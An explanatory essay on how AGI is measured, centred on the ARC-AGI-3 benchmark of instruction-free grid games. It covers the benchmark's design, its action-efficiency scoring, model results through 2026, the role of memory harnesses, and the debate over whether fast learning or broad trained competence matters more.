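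Fast learners score well on this measure because reward missed while learning lowers the total. But an agent also scores well if its designers built in the right behaviour for the simplest environments. The formula makes no deduction for that, which is the main difference from Chollet's measure. K can't be computed in general, so researchers can only approximate the sum.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is more practical. It rates systems separately on performance and on breadth, which is either narrow or general. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The paper rates AlphaZero as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person.

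The grid rates systems by what they can do, regardless of what was needed to achieve it, so the two board-game programs would be in the same cell. However, Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the abilities a general system should have, and ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability by itself.

### Games without instructions

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design. A game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. No text explains what the keys do or how to win, and a model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win.

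The designers tried to keep prior knowledge from helping. The games use only ideas that people have from early childhood, for example that objects persist and collide, or that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

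Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing models through their companies' servers, and 55 more are fully private, for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so studying the public games gives developers limited help.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen it before. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, though a typical person might get stuck in quite a few.

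### Scoring by the number of actions

The foundation scores each level by comparing the number of actions the AI needed with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, or the higher of the middle two counts if an even number of people completed it. The baseline was originally the second-best person's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because in at least one level an early guess could put the best possible result out of reach.

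The calculation is:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², but at most 1.15

game score = Σ (level number × level score) / Σ level numbers

Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Score × level number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
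| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.03 and the level numbers to 15, so the game score is 4.03/15, or 27%, even though the agent finished four of the five levels. Without the squaring, it would be 41%. An agent that doesn't finish the last of five levels can't score above 67%, however fast it plays. The final result is the average score over all games.

A model that finished every level of every game would score 7.8% if it used 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline. This makes the scores easy to misread. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, treats 7.8% as solving fewer than one game in ten.

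The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can think for any length of time between them without penalty. This follows Chollet's definition, which is about experience rather than computing power. Unlike the definition, the score ignores everything that happened before the game began, including training that may have contained more puzzles than a person could attempt in a lifetime. The foundation relies on the novelty of the games to make such training useless.

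### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

In the foundation's first official results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. In July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in early September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November.

Most of the skill that models showed on the foundation's earlier puzzles did not carry over to the ARC-AGI-3 games, although the puzzles and games look similar and share a designer. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, without any exploring. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solved 96.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, but scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2 when it scored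 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

### How much depended on memory

The newest scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. A model's network doesn't change while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to be in the text and reasoning that the harness carries from one move to the next. *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses that ARC Prize uses. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

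| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other Standard scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's results page lists a score of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. This score differs from the model's Standard score, so it presumably comes from the adapter.

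The Provider Adapter came into use after a dispute over test settings. In the summer, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two general settings, one that kept its reasoning between moves and one that summarised old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet replied that such settings are acceptable if every customer can use them and they weren't developed for the test, but that a harness containing knowledge of the benchmark is not. Companies' settings differ, so the adapter scores don't compare models on equal terms. They may still be fairer for comparing models with people, who remember their reasoning between moves.

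Memory explains only part of the rise. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with just its own notes, far above GPT-5.6 Sol's score with its reasoning preserved. On the Standard harness, running Astra on the whole test cost $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting and $48,090 at medium, because it needed many more moves at medium. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards.

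ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to track the position and plan ahead. So by the foundation's measure, the best models now learn these games at least as efficiently as the people who tried them.

### What tools and preparation can buy

A harness made for particular games can raise scores without making a model better at learning. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation has also published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people made, which requires no learning.

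Purpose-built systems have also done well on hidden games. Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The Austrian Fields Model Initiative finished 1.40 points behind, and a team from Nvidia was another 11.86 points back, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The winning systems are open source and can run offline. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general model tested without such preparation, scored 5.81% on the semi-private games. The two sets of games differ, but the large gap suggests that engineering for the task made up for a good deal of missing general ability.

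It is harder to tell whether the leading models had special training. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game with a less familiar combination of rules. Ning thinks this fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The foundation credits the model's gain to better reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

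### When a benchmark becomes a domain

If developers can train for ARC-AGI-3, a high score may show only that training has made their system skilled at a new kind of task. Chollet made the same complaint about chess and Go. The foundation believes this happened to its earlier puzzles. A company could ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct reasoning, until the model had practised on millions. When Gemini 3 was solving a puzzle from the earlier series, its reasoning used the right colours for the numbers in the grid, although the prompt didn't give the colours or name the test, so ARC puzzles must have been well represented in its training data.

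Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but the model can still train on similar games. CoinRun's agents, for example, succeeded on levels they had never seen because those levels came from the same generator as their training levels. To counter this, the foundation makes the hidden games unlike the public ones and excludes systems that it knows were prepared for the test, though it can't inspect the companies' training data.

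A better reply is that each hidden game has new rules, which the model has to work out even if it has practiced on similar games. GPT-6 Astra usually did so in fewer moves than a person, and many of the human players had presumably played puzzle games before too. High scores are therefore evidence of fast learning within a fairly wide domain, small puzzle games on a grid. They are weaker evidence about tasks less like these games.

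The foundation also replaces its tests as models catch up. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require forming new ideas, not just applying known ones.

### Puzzle games as a sample of new tasks

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out language, fast reactions, other people and most of what adults know. Its games are also strongly visual, so a model that is good at finding rules might still fail because it can't read the picture. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested this by rewriting five of the public games, replacing the grids with short strings of text. People needed fewer steps than models in the original games, but not in the rewritten ones. This suggests that part of the early gap came from vision and spatial reasoning, though the text versions were not exact copies because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

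The foundation had argued that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game through the same interface once it had the right strategy. That shows the model could read the screen well enough to carry out a strategy in that game, but discovering the rules from the screen may require reading it more accurately.

ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out language and culture, because people and models differ so much in what they know that a test including them would also measure knowledge. Scores below 1% were enough to show that models couldn't efficiently learn something many people pick up in minutes. But because of this restriction, a score of 100% doesn't show that a model can learn a trade, or a game that depends on bluffing, as efficiently as a person can.

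### Broad competence and fast learning

Learning efficiency may also be the wrong thing to worry about. Alberto points out that when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, it was already contributing to research mathematics and had carried out part of another model's training by itself. A company that needs working software gets the same benefit whether the model learned to program from a thousand examples or a billion. If developers can train a system in one domain after another, it could become competent at most kinds of work without ever learning as efficiently as a person. *Levels of AGI* would rate such a system highly, and an employer might too.

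Chollet's side can reply that training builds skill only in some fields. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current models can automate a field if their training covers it well and a program can check their answers. Collecting the data and building the checks is expensive, and for some tasks nobody has done it. The paper also claims that models remain tied to the fields they know. That claim is less well supported now, because it was made when models scored below 1% on the foundation's own test of unfamiliar games.

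The two qualities have since improved together. Faisal reports that the foundation links the year's results to proofs in mathematics, including one of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The foundation thinks both depend on setting goals, planning, memory and exploration. The connection is plausible, but a model can also improve at games and mathematics in the same year because its developers trained it harder on each.

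Learning efficiency matters more when the work changes quickly. A popular programming language will be much the same next month, so a model that has practised on it can keep using what it learned. A bank that faces a new kind of fraud may have only a few dozen labelled cases when it needs to respond, and it can't infer from its detector's long record of success against older methods how much the detector will learn from those new cases.
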